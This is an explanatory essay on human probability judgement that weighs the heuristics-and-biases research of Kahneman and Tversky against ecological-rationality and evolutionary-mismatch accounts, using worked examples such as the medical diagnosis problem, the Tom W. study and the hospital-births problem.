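# Is human probability judgement flawed in itself or only under modern conditions?

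## What it means to judge probabilities well

People judge probability when they estimate how likely it is that it will rain tomorrow, that a lump is a tumour, or that a half-remembered fact is correct. Psychologists have compared such estimates with probability theory for more than half a century, and have found errors that recur across groups and tend to run in the same direction. They disagree about the cause. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began the research now called the heuristics and biases programme, and their results lowered an opinion of intuitive statistics that had been fairly high in the 1960s. They traced the errors to heuristics, simple procedures that use only part of the available information. Gerd Gigerenzer and others replied that a way of judging should be assessed by how well it fits the environment in which people use it, a view called ecological rationality. They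 argue that many of the errors appear only because experimenters pose questions in a form that human minds did not evolve to handle.

Whether human probability judgement is flawed depends in part on what counts as a flaw, and the research uses more than one standard.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often she is right. A calibrated person who says "80%" on many occasions is right on 80% of them. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example that someone who says "80%" is overconfident if she is right on only 70% of those occasions and underconfident if she is right on 95%. A single outcome cannot show bad calibration, so a person who gives 70% to a claim that proves false has not necessarily made a mistake. But if she gives 70% to 10,000 unrelated claims and only 25 of them are true, something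 is wrong with her probabilities.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve and worth little. Take a town where it rains on 60 days in 200. One forecaster says "30%" every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, and nobody learns from her whether to take an umbrella. A colleague says "90%" on 50 of the mornings, and rain follows on 45 of them; on the other 150 he says "10%", and rain follows on 15. He is perfectly calibrated too, but his forecasts separate the wet days from the dry ones. The meteorologist Allan Murphy called this ability resolution, and Lichtenstein and colleagues set out the formula in which he combined it with calibration. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, square the distance between each forecast and what happened, and take the average. Then

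average squared error = c(1 − c) + miscalibration − resolution

Here c is the overall proportion of rainy days. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the proportion of rainy days among those given that probability. Resolution is the average squared gap between those proportions and c. For both forecasters, c(1 − c) is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and miscalibration is zero. Resolution is zero for the woman who always says "30%" and 0.12 for her colleague, so her error is 0.21 and his is 0.09. Accuracy, meaning how close a person's probabilities are to what happens, therefore requires knowledge as well as calibration.

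### Coherence

A person's probability judgements are coherent if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability, whether or not they fit the facts. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that a friend will come to dinner and a 60% chance that her brother will. *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* gives bounds for the probability that both will come. It must be at least the sum of the two probabilities minus 1 and at most the smaller of the two, so any answer from 20% to 60% is coherent. An answer of 70% commits the conjunction error, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them.

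Incoherent probability judgements are a disadvantage whatever the facts turn out to be. Someone who gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain should, by her own estimates, be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for another worth £1 if it stays dry. She then spends £1.20 to collect £1, whatever the weather. Her two squared errors also add up to 0.52 either way, whereas answering 50% to both would have reduced the sum to 0.50. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) cites the general theorem that this illustrates: under reasonable measures of accuracy, for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that does better however things turn out.

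However, a person's probability judgements can be coherent and still be wrong. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, quotes the psychologist Jonathan Baron's example of a person who gives a coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails. These judgements are coherent because they add up to 100%, but they don't match the coin's actual chances. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, reviewed theorems showing that a coherent person should expect to be calibrated only under certain conditions.

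Early evidence suggested that coherence and accuracy hardly go together in practice. Zhu and colleagues mention a study in which more expert doctors gave more accurate estimates but not more coherent ones, and another in which accuracy and coherence were almost unrelated among professional economists. In a more sensitive test, they asked 268 people, from poker novices to habitual players, how often various three-card combinations would come up in 1,000 deals, and asked equivalent questions about coloured balls in an urn. Since perfectly accurate answers are automatically coherent, they compared the coherence of one set of answers with the accuracy of a different set. Of 30 such correlations in each group, 25 were significantly positive among the novices, 16 among the occasional players and 27 among the experts, and none was significantly negative. Cards are a favourable case, because the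 true probabilities are fixed and known. The researchers also calculated that the link in some of the earlier studies was probably too weak for those studies to detect.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond, whose argument Dunwoody examines, held that verdicts on human competence depend on the standard used. In his account, Kahneman and Tversky mostly tested coherence and reached pessimistic conclusions, while Gigerenzer and his colleagues mostly tested fit with the facts and reached hopeful ones. The choice of standard can explain only part of the disagreement, though, because the two sides have also disagreed about problems for which they accept the same right answer.

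### Bayes's theorem and the diagnosis problem

The best known of those problems calls for Bayes's theorem. The theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis after evidence, and it needs two kinds of input: the base rate, which is how common something is in a population before any evidence about the particular case, and the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true or false. With H for the hypothesis and D for the evidence,

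P(H given D) = P(H) × P(D given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(D given H) + P(not H) × P(D given not H)]

The numerator is the probability that the hypothesis is true and the evidence turns up. The denominator adds to this the probability that the hypothesis is false and the evidence turns up anyway.

In the medical diagnosis problem, a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people. A test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of healthy people test positive. If someone tests positive and you know nothing about their symptoms, what is the chance that they have the disease?

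Suppose the test detects every ill person. The probability of being ill and testing positive is then 0.1% × 100% = 0.1%, and the probability of being healthy and testing positive is 99.9% × 5% = 4.995%. Positive results therefore make up 5.095% of all results, and the probability that a person who tests positive is ill is 0.1 ÷ 5.095, or about 2%.

Casscells and colleagues (1978) put the question to faculty, staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School. Only 18% of them answered 2%, while 45% answered 95%, presumably by taking the false positive rate away from 100. The result became a standard exhibit for base-rate neglect, which is giving the base rate less weight than Bayes's theorem requires. It has also lasted. According to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, a repetition that appeared in 2014 drew 14 correct answers from 61 doctors, hospital staff and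 medical students, and 95% was again the commonest reply. (Psychologists have since put the same problem in counts of people, with very different results.)

How harshly one should judge the Harvard respondents depends on what the question left out. The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (1996) point out in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?* that 2% follows only if the test catches every ill person, which the original wording did not mention, and only if the person tested is a random member of the population. The missing detection rate makes little difference, since the answer would still be 1.6% if the test caught only 80% of the ill. The starting probability matters far more. Few people take a test for a rare disease at random, and a doctor who thought a patient had a 10% chance of being ill before the test should raise that to 69% after a positive result. An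 answer somewhat above 2% is therefore defensible, but 95% is much harder to defend, because it requires a starting probability of about 49% and the question rules out any knowledge of symptoms that could justify one.

### One event and a class of events

The diagnosis problem concerns the probability that one person who tests positive has the disease. Bayes's theorem gives the same figure for the share of all people testing positive who have it. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether the figure means anything when applied to one person. Frequentists define probability as the relative frequency of something in a class of events, so for them a single event has no probability. Subjectivists, whom statisticians usually call Bayesians, define it as a degree of confidence, which a person can have about a single event.

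Cosmides and Tooby explain the frequentist's difficulty with an updated example from the mathematician Richard von Mises. Mrs X is 49 and healthy, and her mother had breast cancer. Suppose that in a given year 4% of women between 35 and 50 get the disease, as do 11% of women between 45 and 90, and 22% of women between 45 and 90 whose mothers had it. Mrs X belongs to all three classes, so a frequentist cannot say which figure is hers. Narrower classes describe her more closely but include fewer women, until she is the only one left and there is no meaningful frequency. A frequentist can still say that treating every woman who tests positive would save more lives than treating none, and can treat Mrs X for that reason without claiming that she has a probability of her own.

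We can't check the 70% that a person gives to a single claim, so we measure calibration by grouping all the claims she gave 70% and checking what share of them came true.

Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, insist that this distinction is independent of the one between percentages and whole numbers, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, "10% of people are infected" uses a percentage to describe a class, while "10 chances in 100 that she is infected" uses whole numbers to describe one person. An experimenter who replaces "what is the chance that this person is ill?" with "how many of these people are ill?" may change both at once, and then cannot tell which change made the difference.

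### Five explanations of the errors

Psychologists and philosophers have offered several explanations for why people get such problems wrong. Some of these explanations are compatible, and a single improvement, such as more people answering correctly when a question is reworded, will often fit more than one. They differ on which changes should reduce an error and which should have no effect.

The mind's shortcuts may err by nature. The philosopher Stich, in *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, explains this claim using a distinction from linguistics between competence, the rules a person carries in the head, and performance, what the person manages to do with them when tired, drunk or distracted. On the bleak reading of the heuristics and biases programme, people make errors like those at Harvard because their competence lacks the rules of probability and relies instead on heuristics that often give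 the right answer. If so, the errors should persist among experts and among people who know about them, much as an optical illusion persists after one has measured the lines. They should also occur under natural conditions, wherever the cue that a heuristic relies on does not match the true probability. Improvement under a new wording would not refute this account, since the new wording may have allowed a heuristic to produce the right answer.

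The problem may instead be that conditions have changed. An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait fails because present conditions differ in a relevant respect from those in which it was selected. Cosmides and Tooby argue that nobody in the ancestral environment could observe a 25% chance of a successful hunt, but people could observe that five of the last twenty hunts had succeeded. They compare a mind given percentages to a calculator that is built for decimal numbers but receives binary ones. It treats "10" as ten when the user meant two, though its arithmetic is sound. They expect people to do better with frequencies than with single-event probabilities, and better still the more fully a problem brings frequencies to mind. In the strong version of the hypothesis, people's answers will then conform at least partly to Bayes's theorem. Clearer wording that keeps the percentages should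 help much less.

A third possibility is that the experiments are at fault. Dunwoody reports an objection by the psychologist Jonathan Koehler that situations outside the laboratory rarely fit Bayes's theorem clearly enough to have one right answer. In another textbook problem, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was blue, and 15% of the city's cabs are blue. The official solution takes 15% as the starting probability, but Cosmides and Tooby remark that a sensible person might think a small firm's drivers are worse trained or more likely to flee, and so start from a different figure. The word "probability" is also ambiguous, since in ordinary speech it can mean the weight of the evidence. If the experiments produce the errors, the errors should disappear when the questions are unambiguous and fairly sampled, whether they use percentages or counts.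 People who fail in the laboratory should also do no worse than others in daily life.

Perhaps any finite mind would err if it had to work from few or noisy observations. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater propose that the brain estimates probabilities from a small sample of instances rather than storing them. Small samples often give extreme results. For example, something that happens one time in ten will be absent from 73% of samples of three. Correcting for this with a general prior expectation makes the estimates more accurate but also makes them incoherent. On this view, a natural format would not remove the errors. They should shrink as the sample grows, and they should have affected hunter-gatherers as much as they affect students. The poker experiment gives the idea some support, because participants answered in frequencies out of 1,000 and still overestimated the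 rarest combinations and underestimated the most common ones.

Some false beliefs may also have been useful. Cosmides and Tooby imagine a tree that might conceal a predator. Even if 95 such trees in 100 have proved safe, a detour is worth making whenever being eaten is more than twenty times as bad as the extra walk. An animal that treats every such tree as occupied is then usually wrong but still better off. However, one can put the risk at exactly 5% and still walk round the tree, so the idea explains errors of probability judgement only if the caution affects the estimate itself. If it does, the error should lean towards whichever mistake used to do less harm, and should grow as the difference in harm widens. Changing percentages into counts would not reduce the error, and it would appear at full strength under ancestral conditions.

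## Judging by resemblance and by ease of recall

If shortcuts cause people's errors about probability, psychologists should be able to identify each shortcut and the errors it produces. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that a person who faces a hard question about probability often answers an easier one instead. Kahneman and Frederick (2002) call this attribute substitution in *Representativeness Revisited*. Suppose you read about a quiet man who collects old maps and have to say how likely he is to be a geography teacher. The probability is hard to work out, but you can tell at once how much he resembles your idea of a geography teacher. If the resemblance is strong, you give a high probability, perhaps without noticing that you have answered a different question.

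Judging probability by resemblance gives about the right answer when the two go together, as they often do. When they don't, you will overlook facts that affect the probability but not the resemblance, such as how few geography teachers there are. Details that strengthen the resemblance will also raise your estimate, even if they make the event less probable. Kahneman and Tversky used this to explain the conjunction errors people make about Linda, a fictional woman who sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

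### Resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky called judging by resemblance the representativeness heuristic. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972), they tested it with a sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., supposedly written by a psychologist while Tom was still at school. Tom is intelligent but not creative, likes tidy systems, writes dull prose with corny puns and has little sympathy for other people. A group of 114 psychology graduate students ranked nine fields of study by how likely Tom was to be studying each one. Another 69 people ranked the same nine fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. A further 65 people, who did not see the sketch, estimated the percentage of graduate students in each field.

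The rankings by likelihood and by similarity were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97 (perfect agreement would be 1). The correlation between likelihood and estimated base rate was −0.65, so the psychology students tended to rank more common fields as less likely. More than 95% of them thought Tom was more likely to study computer science, with an estimated base rate of 7%, than humanities or education, with 20%. That answer is consistent with Bayes's theorem if such a sketch is at least three times as common among computer science students as among humanities and education students. But the students had little faith in the kind of personality test behind the sketch, estimating that predictions from such tests would pick the right field 23% of the time. On the estimated base rates, always naming humanities and education would be right 20% of the time.

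The researchers had not told these students that Tom was a randomly chosen graduate student, and Gigerenzer later objected to this. In a larger study in the same paper, they told participants that the five sketches had been chosen at random. They also told 55 people that predictions from such sketches were right 55% of the time, and told 50 others that the figure was 27%. The people given the lower figure should have ranked the fields closer to the base rates. They were less confident on average (56% against 70%), but their rankings were just as far from the base rates. When the people in this study ranked the fields for "Don", about whom they were told nothing, their rankings followed the base rates, with a correlation of 0.74. They evidently knew the base rates and could use them, but didn't when they had a description of the person.

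The instructions in the engineer and lawyer study stated the base rate, which removed any doubt about whether people had it in mind. Participants read five short descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from interviews with 100 men, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. The researchers told 85 participants that the 100 men were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other 86 that they were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. They promised a bonus for answers close to those of experts. One description was of Jack, who takes no interest in politics and enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

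This design makes it possible to calculate how much the base rate should matter without knowing how informative the descriptions are. Bayes's theorem can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the description = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the description is among engineers than among lawyers. It is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one compares their odds. The odds given by the group told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers should therefore be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the odds given by the group told the reverse. If the group told there were 30 engineers gives a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the group told there were 70 should give him 84%. Over the five descriptions, the groups' actual averages were 50% and 55%, respectively.

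The description of Dick, a fictional man, produced the clearest result. It mentions his ability, motivation and popularity with colleagues, and gives no clue to his profession. The right answers were therefore 30% in one group and 70% in the other, but the median answer in both was 50%. When the groups were asked about a man with no description, the medians were exactly 30% and 70%.

Later experimenters found conditions in which the base rate has more influence. According to Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), these include reading the base rate after the description, seeing it vary from one question to the next, and being encouraged to think like a statistician. Gigerenzer and two colleagues tested another condition, in which the descriptions were repeatedly drawn at random. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), Gigerenzer concluded that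 base-rate neglect disappears if people do the drawing themselves. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the answers in that experiment still deviated from the Bayesian solution in the direction of resemblance, by 6.6% to 15.5%, for all six informative descriptions. Visible random sampling therefore seems to reduce the error without removing it. Kahneman and Tversky also softened their position. In 1972 they wrote that people largely ignore base rates when they have a description, but in 1996 they wrote that people generally underweight stated base rates without ignoring them.

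### Small samples and large ones

Sample size also affects probability without affecting resemblance. In *Subjective Probability* (1972), Kahneman and Tversky described a town with two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies born were boys.

Such a day in the smaller hospital needs at least ten boys among 15 babies. There are 32,768 possible sequences of 15 births, all about equally likely, and 4,944 of them contain ten or more boys, so the chance is about 15%. The larger hospital needs at least 28 boys among 45 babies, and the chance of that is about 7%. The smaller hospital should therefore record roughly 55 such days a year and the larger one roughly 25. Of 50 Stanford undergraduates who answered this version, 28 said the numbers would be about the same, 12 chose the larger hospital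 and only ten chose the smaller. Representativeness predicts this, because a 60% share of boys resembles the population equally well whether there were 15 births or 45.

The researchers also asked separate groups of Israeli pupils how often various proportions of boys would occur on days with 10, 100 or 1,000 births. The three groups gave indistinguishable answers. Even for 1,000 births, the pupils spread their estimates about as widely as would be correct for five births. The same pattern appeared when the question was about men's average height, which the pupils knew from daily life, so unfamiliar material does not explain the result.

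Another of their experiments shows the substitution almost directly. In one deck of cards, five-sixths have an X and the rest an O, and in a second deck the proportions are reversed. Someone picks a deck at random, draws 12 cards and gets eight X's and four O's. Participants were asked how likely it was that the cards came from the deck with mostly X's. Each X multiplies the odds by five and each O divides them by five, so the odds are 5⁴, or 625 to 1, and the probability is over 99%. The typical answer was close to two-thirds, the share of X's in the sample. In all ten versions of the problem the median answer was close to that share, and making the two decks more alike had no effect. The evidence was given as counts of cards, though the question was about a single deck.

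Experts may also confuse a strong impression with a strong prediction, even when the material is familiar. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky report a study of the Israeli Army board that selects officers. Its assessors observed candidates for several days, then predicted the final training grades of more than 200 successful ones. They knew from earlier research that their assessments correlated only about 0.2 to 0.4 with results. With correlations that low, the best predictions stay near the average and vary only 20% to 40% as much as the grades. Yet the assessors' predictions varied as much as the real grades, except that they predicted too few failures.

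### Ease of recall

People can also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. It works fairly well because common things are usually easier to recall. But when examples are easy to recall for some reason other than frequency, people are likely to overestimate how common they are.

This account requires that people can tell how easily they could recall things without recalling many of them. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) gave 28 people seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. The estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people actually listed. The researchers then played recordings of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less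 famous women. People asked to recall the names remembered on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Of the 99 people asked instead whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Because the true numbers differed by only one, the experiment shows the direction of the bias but doesn't measure its size.

Their best-known demonstration used the letters K, L, N, R and V, which all occur more often in third place than in first in English words of three or more letters. But words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. Of 152 people, 105 judged the first position to be more common for most of the five letters. For each letter, the median estimate was that it appeared in first place twice as often as in third.

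Although this became a standard textbook example, it has not held up well. Of the 20 English consonants, 12 are more common in first place than in third. Someone who knew only that might reasonably guess "first" for any consonant, and would be wrong about all five because the experimenters had picked exceptions. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested German speakers on 13 letters, including vowels, and asked about the first and second positions. They also measured availability instead of assuming it. They gave 131 students ten seconds to write down as many words as they could with a given letter in first or second place, and timed 20 others as they thought of a single word. On both measures, and for every letter, words with the letter in first place came to mind at least as easily as words with it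 in second place. If people judged by availability, they should not have favoured the second position for any letter.

In three further studies with 581 students in all, people did favour the second position for letters that are commoner there. Their estimates followed the true order but were squeezed towards the middle, roughly according to the rule

estimated % in first position = true % − 0.7 × (true % − 50)

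This rule gives an estimate of 38% for a letter that is in first place 10% of the time, and 62% for one that is there 90% of the time. In the second study, in which 390 people each judged one letter, the rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the estimates, compared with 0.35 and 0.45 for the two measures of availability. Having people list words immediately beforehand, which should encourage judging by recall, raised the estimates slightly but did not change their order. An earlier English study by the psychologist Peter White supports the same conclusion. People correctly placed all five of the consonants he added that are more common in first place, as well as N, R and V from the original set.

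The squeezing cannot explain what happened in 1973, since it would leave every estimate on the correct side of 50%. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the original participants may have failed to leave out words of one and two letters. Whatever the reason, their results fit ecological rationality rather well. People meet letters in their natural proportions whenever they read, and they get the order right when the test letters are not a selection of exceptions. The famous names are harder for that view to accommodate. People heard those names one at a time and answered a question about which group was larger, with no percentages or single-event probabilities involved, and most of them were still wrong. (Psychologists have applied availability to many other judgements, among them judged causes of death, which Pachur, in *The perception of dramatic risks*, re-examines.)

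The third heuristic is anchoring, in which people start from a number at hand and adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave another group the same time to estimate the product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Someone who multiplies from the left reaches 336 after three numbers in the descending order but only 6 in the ascending order. At the time, the researchers described this as extrapolation from a partial calculation. They also found that arbitrary starting numbers influenced estimates of the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The multiplication task involves neither percentages nor the chance of a single event, so a mismatch between those formats and the mind could not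 explain the error there.

### What the programme claimed

Many readers concluded that ordinary people lack the competence to reason well about probability, a bleak view that Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet (2012) discuss in *Rethinking Rationality*. Kahneman and Tversky themselves claimed less. In *Subjective Probability*, they suggested that people probably adopt heuristics because these often work. They thought that people could learn the rule about sample size, perhaps without much difficulty, but did not follow it when left to themselves.

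Kahneman and Tversky studied errors partly to find out how judgement works, and compared this with research on vision. A mountain looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one. The mistake shows that people use haze to judge distance, and nobody concludes from it that human eyesight is bad. Kahneman and Tversky made the same comparison for errors that disappear when a problem is reworded. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, vanishes when a rectangular frame surrounds the figures, but it still needs an explanation. The two also denied ever saying that heuristics operate regardless of how a problem is presented.

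Still, the pessimistic interpretation has a basis in the 1972 paper. Kahneman and Tversky wrote there that man "is not Bayesian at all", and called their findings on sample size discouraging for anyone who regards people as reasonable intuitive statisticians. They also considered whether people go wrong only with unfamiliar random processes. They saw little evidence for this, since people meet endless examples in everyday life, such as the sexes of babies and the hands dealt in card games, and still fail to learn how samples behave. This comes close to directly denying the mismatch explanation, although the experiments in that paper did not test what people learn from experience.

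### Replications

Most of the experiments on representativeness seem to replicate. In a preregistered online study, 623 people answered nine problems from *Subjective Probability*, and eight of the nine original results recurred. Chan and Feldman have planned a similar test of the first seven studies in the 1973 journal version of *On the Psychology of Prediction*, with a target of 800 people. In May 2024, Rahal accepted their plan in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, on behalf of a service that reviews studies before researchers collect the data.

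The reviewers' comments on that plan show how hard it now is to repeat these experiments without earlier studies affecting people's answers. Each participant would answer all seven studies, and answering one might affect how they approached the next. One reviewer suggested separately analysing each person's answers to the first study they saw. Another checked a sample of his own from the website that would supply the participants, and found that the median person had already taken part in 1,719 studies.

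A successful replication also does not show why people neglect sample size. If most people again see no difference between the two hospitals, they might be judging by resemblance, or they might never have learned that small samples vary more.

### Are the labels too vague?

Gigerenzer argued in a 1991 paper that the heuristics are too vague to explain errors in judgement, calling them "largely undefined concepts" that "can post hoc be used to explain almost everything". If an estimate is too high, one can say that examples came easily to mind, and if it ignores the base rate, one can say that the person judged by resemblance. Unless researchers specify beforehand what counts as resemblance or ease, and when people will rely on each, no result could contradict the theory. Sedlmeier and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tested availability. They had to define "ease" themselves,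 and tried both the number of words recalled and the speed of recalling one. Both versions failed, but they conceded that they could not refute every possible version.

*Availability* reports an experiment in which people looked at a grid of six rows, each with five X's and one O, and considered all the paths from top to bottom that pass through one symbol in each row. Paths with five X's and one O make up 40% of the total, and paths with six X's make up 33%, but 54 of 73 people thought six X's was more common. The researchers then described a game in which six players each draw a card from a deck where five-sixths of the cards are X's. The mathematics is the same, but this time 71 of 82 people correctly judged five X's and one O to be more common. The researchers, who had predicted both results, argued that a picture of individual paths leads people to judge by availability, because all-X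 paths are the easiest to trace, and that a stated proportion leads them to judge by representativeness, because five X's out of six matches the deck exactly. But since the two heuristics give opposite answers to the same problem, the theory yields a prediction only when combined with a rule about which one people will use. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people use availability when a problem draws attention to individual cases and representativeness when it draws attention to general features. This rule is helpful, but applying it takes a good deal of judgement.

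In their reply, Kahneman and Tversky said that representativeness needs no prior definition because experimenters can measure it. In the Tom W. study, one group ranked the fields by similarity and another ranked them by likelihood, and the two rankings could have disagreed. Research on loudness or fairness likewise relies on what those words mean to the participants. Kahneman and Tversky also answered the complaint that they had not fully specified when each heuristic applies, saying that much good psychology would fail the same test. For example, the Gestalt rules of similarity and good continuation are valuable descriptions of how people group shapes, even though they do not determine the grouping in every picture.

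The reply is convincing where someone has taken the separate measurement. The correlation of 0.97 between two groups' rankings, and the finding that the names people recall best belong to the sex they think more numerous, are measured results, not explanations made up after the event. The reply is much less convincing where nobody has measured anything, as in the cab problem, in which a witness says that a cab was a colour shared by only 15% of the city's cabs. When Kahneman and Tversky posed it, the median answer implied an 80% chance that the witness was right, which ignores the 15%. The correct figure is 41%. This is base-rate neglect as complete as in the case of Dick. Yet the problem contains no personality sketch and no stereotype for anything to resemble, so either "representativeness" has to be broadened to include trust in a witness, or people also neglect base rates for some other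 reason.

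## The mismatch argument and what it has to show

People may also neglect base rates because the numbers reach them in a form that their ancestors never met. That would make the error an evolutionary mismatch. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, illustrate the idea with aquatic insects that lay their eggs on solar panels, wasting them. The insects find water by the polarised light it reflects, and solar panels provide this cue more strongly than water does. Adding white borders that do not polarise light made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

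### The premises

Applied to errors of probability judgement, the argument has four premises:

1. An identifiable mechanism in the mind produces the error.
2. That mechanism served people well in the ancestral environment.
3. A specified feature of that environment has changed.
4. Restoring the feature removes the error.

If all four premises are true, the change in conditions causes the error, and the mechanism is not flawed in itself. Most of the psychological experiments test only whether restoring a feature of the earlier conditions removes the error. Lloyd and colleagues hold that a mismatch is confirmed by degrees, as more parts of the explanation gain support, so the other premises need their own evidence.

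Base-rate neglect is an outcome, and researchers have to identify the mechanism that produces it. The same is true of atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries. Perhaps nobody in the ancestral environment had the disease, in which case it cannot be the trait that evolved. It would result from inherited traits interacting with the modern diet, and researchers would have to find out which traits and which foods. For base-rate neglect, they have to explain how people use a percentage, and why this leads so many of them to answer 95% to the diagnosis problem rather than 50% or 5%.

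Cosmides and Tooby propose that people have a mechanism that works on counts and cannot process percentages. In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, the philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002) argue that this explains why people fail to reach the right answer, but not why their wrong answers follow a pattern. Something else must produce the pattern, and they found that evolutionary psychologists had no detailed theory of what it was. It could even be one of the heuristics Kahneman and Tversky proposed, such as representativeness.

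Showing that the mechanism once worked well requires knowledge of the past. This is easy for the insects, because ponds still exist. For human traits, even the relevant period can be hard to identify. Lloyd and colleagues argue that each trait has its own ancestral environment, meaning the conditions that shaped it. Some genes that affect human appetite are so old that nematode worms have them too, while the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread only after people began to keep dairy animals. If people share with other foraging animals an ability to track how often food turns up, the relevant environment is much older than any human group. Present-day hunter-gatherers can provide evidence about more recent periods, though researchers have to interpret it cautiously.

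A trait can also cause a mismatch without ever having been useful. Birds on remote islands often have no fear of mammals. Fearlessness may have freed them to do other things, or it may have spread because nothing selected against it. Either way, it became disastrous when predatory mammals arrived. An error of judgement could likewise have been harmless in the past and be harmful now. But anyone who says that natural selection equipped people to judge probabilities well has to show that doing so was an advantage.

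A mismatch argument has to name the feature of the environment that changed, because some errors are as old as the mechanism that produces them. Pointing out that a student filling in a questionnaire is in an odd environment doesn't do this. Certain aquatic insects prefer ponds without fish but cannot always tell which ponds those are, so in every generation some lay their eggs among fish, which kill most of the larvae. This happens even though the ponds have not changed, because the insects' method has never been fully reliable. If hunter-gatherers judged by resemblance and made the same mistakes as Kahneman and Tversky's participants, then representativeness is also an old method that was never fully reliable. Small samples, for example, are nothing new, so neglect of sample size is a poor candidate for a mismatch unless people now encounter samples in a new way.

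Restoring the old conditions is the most direct test, but the result can mislead. The white borders kept insects away by breaking up the large surfaces they look for. A remedy can therefore succeed without recreating ancestral conditions, and the evidence that the insects' behaviour is a mismatch comes separately, from the finding that solar panels imitate water. Restoration can also fail when the mismatch is real. Lloyd and colleagues attribute much poor eyesight to the time people now spend indoors, focusing at short distances while their eyes are developing, but a short-sighted adult who goes outside still needs glasses. Similarly, if childhood experience shapes how people judge probability, a few questions phrased in counts may come too late to help them.

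### Four things that may have changed

The change psychologists have discussed most is the shift from presenting information as counts to presenting it as percentages. If this shift causes the error, presenting the same facts as counts should remove it.

People may also misjudge probabilities now because they hear about an unrepresentative sample of events. Suppose that a group of 500 people has one killing every ten years, and everyone in the group hears about it, while a country of 60 million has 600 killings a year, all reported in the news. Each person in the country is twenty times safer than each person in the group, but hears about a killing more than once a day. Someone in the country who judges danger by the cases she can recall will greatly overestimate it, although the same method would have worked well in the small group. She already hears about the cases one at a time, so presenting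 them as counts would not help unless she also learned how many people they came from. Her error comes from applying the availability heuristic to the cases in the news, so the heuristics and mismatch explanations can both be correct.

The harm done by different kinds of error may also have changed. If, according to error management theory, selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful kind, returning people to the ancestral environment would not make their judgements more accurate, though it might make the bias useful again. The last premise of this version of the argument must therefore be that restoring the old conditions would remove the harm but not the error.

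Finally, events themselves may now follow different patterns. Gamblers often believe that a number that has not come up for a while is due. This belief, known as the gambler's fallacy, is false on a fair roulette wheel because each spin is independent of the last. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out that many natural events are different. After five days of rain, a dry day may be more likely because spells of bad weather tend to end. If events followed natural patterns again, the same expectations would be correct.

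Experimenters therefore have to know which version of the mismatch argument they are testing. If people make the same prediction about a roulette wheel when they see its past results as counts, that is evidence against the format explanation but not against the pattern explanation, under which people should still expect the wheel to behave like the weather. Similarly, the fact that counts help people solve the diagnosis problem is not evidence about why people overestimate crime.

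### Errors that exist only in the laboratory

Critics of the heuristics and biases programme often also complain that people judge well in modern life and fail only at laboratory puzzles. *Can evolution get us off the hook?* (Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, 2014) separates this complaint from the appeal to evolution. The two are easy to confuse because psychologists use the term "ecologically valid" for both. It can mean that a task resembles what people do today, or, as the evolutionary psychologists Haselton and Nettle use it, that the task resembles something people did repeatedly over evolutionary time. Reading a test report with a false positive rate of 5% is ecologically valid only in the first sense, because doctors read such reports today but nobody read anything like them in the ancestral environment.

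If percentages cause base-rate neglect, a doctor with such a report on her desk should make the error in her clinic, where percentages are common. If the artificial setting of the experiment causes it, she should make the error only in experiments.

The complaint about laboratories does not depend on an evolutionary premise. Gigerenzer, for instance, has defended doctors who seem to ignore a base rate, arguing that real patients are not a random sample. Boudry and colleagues accept this kind of defence, saying that if participants could not have known which question the experimenter meant, "there was no illusion in the first place". Researchers can test the defence by making the question unambiguous, or by studying people at work and at home.

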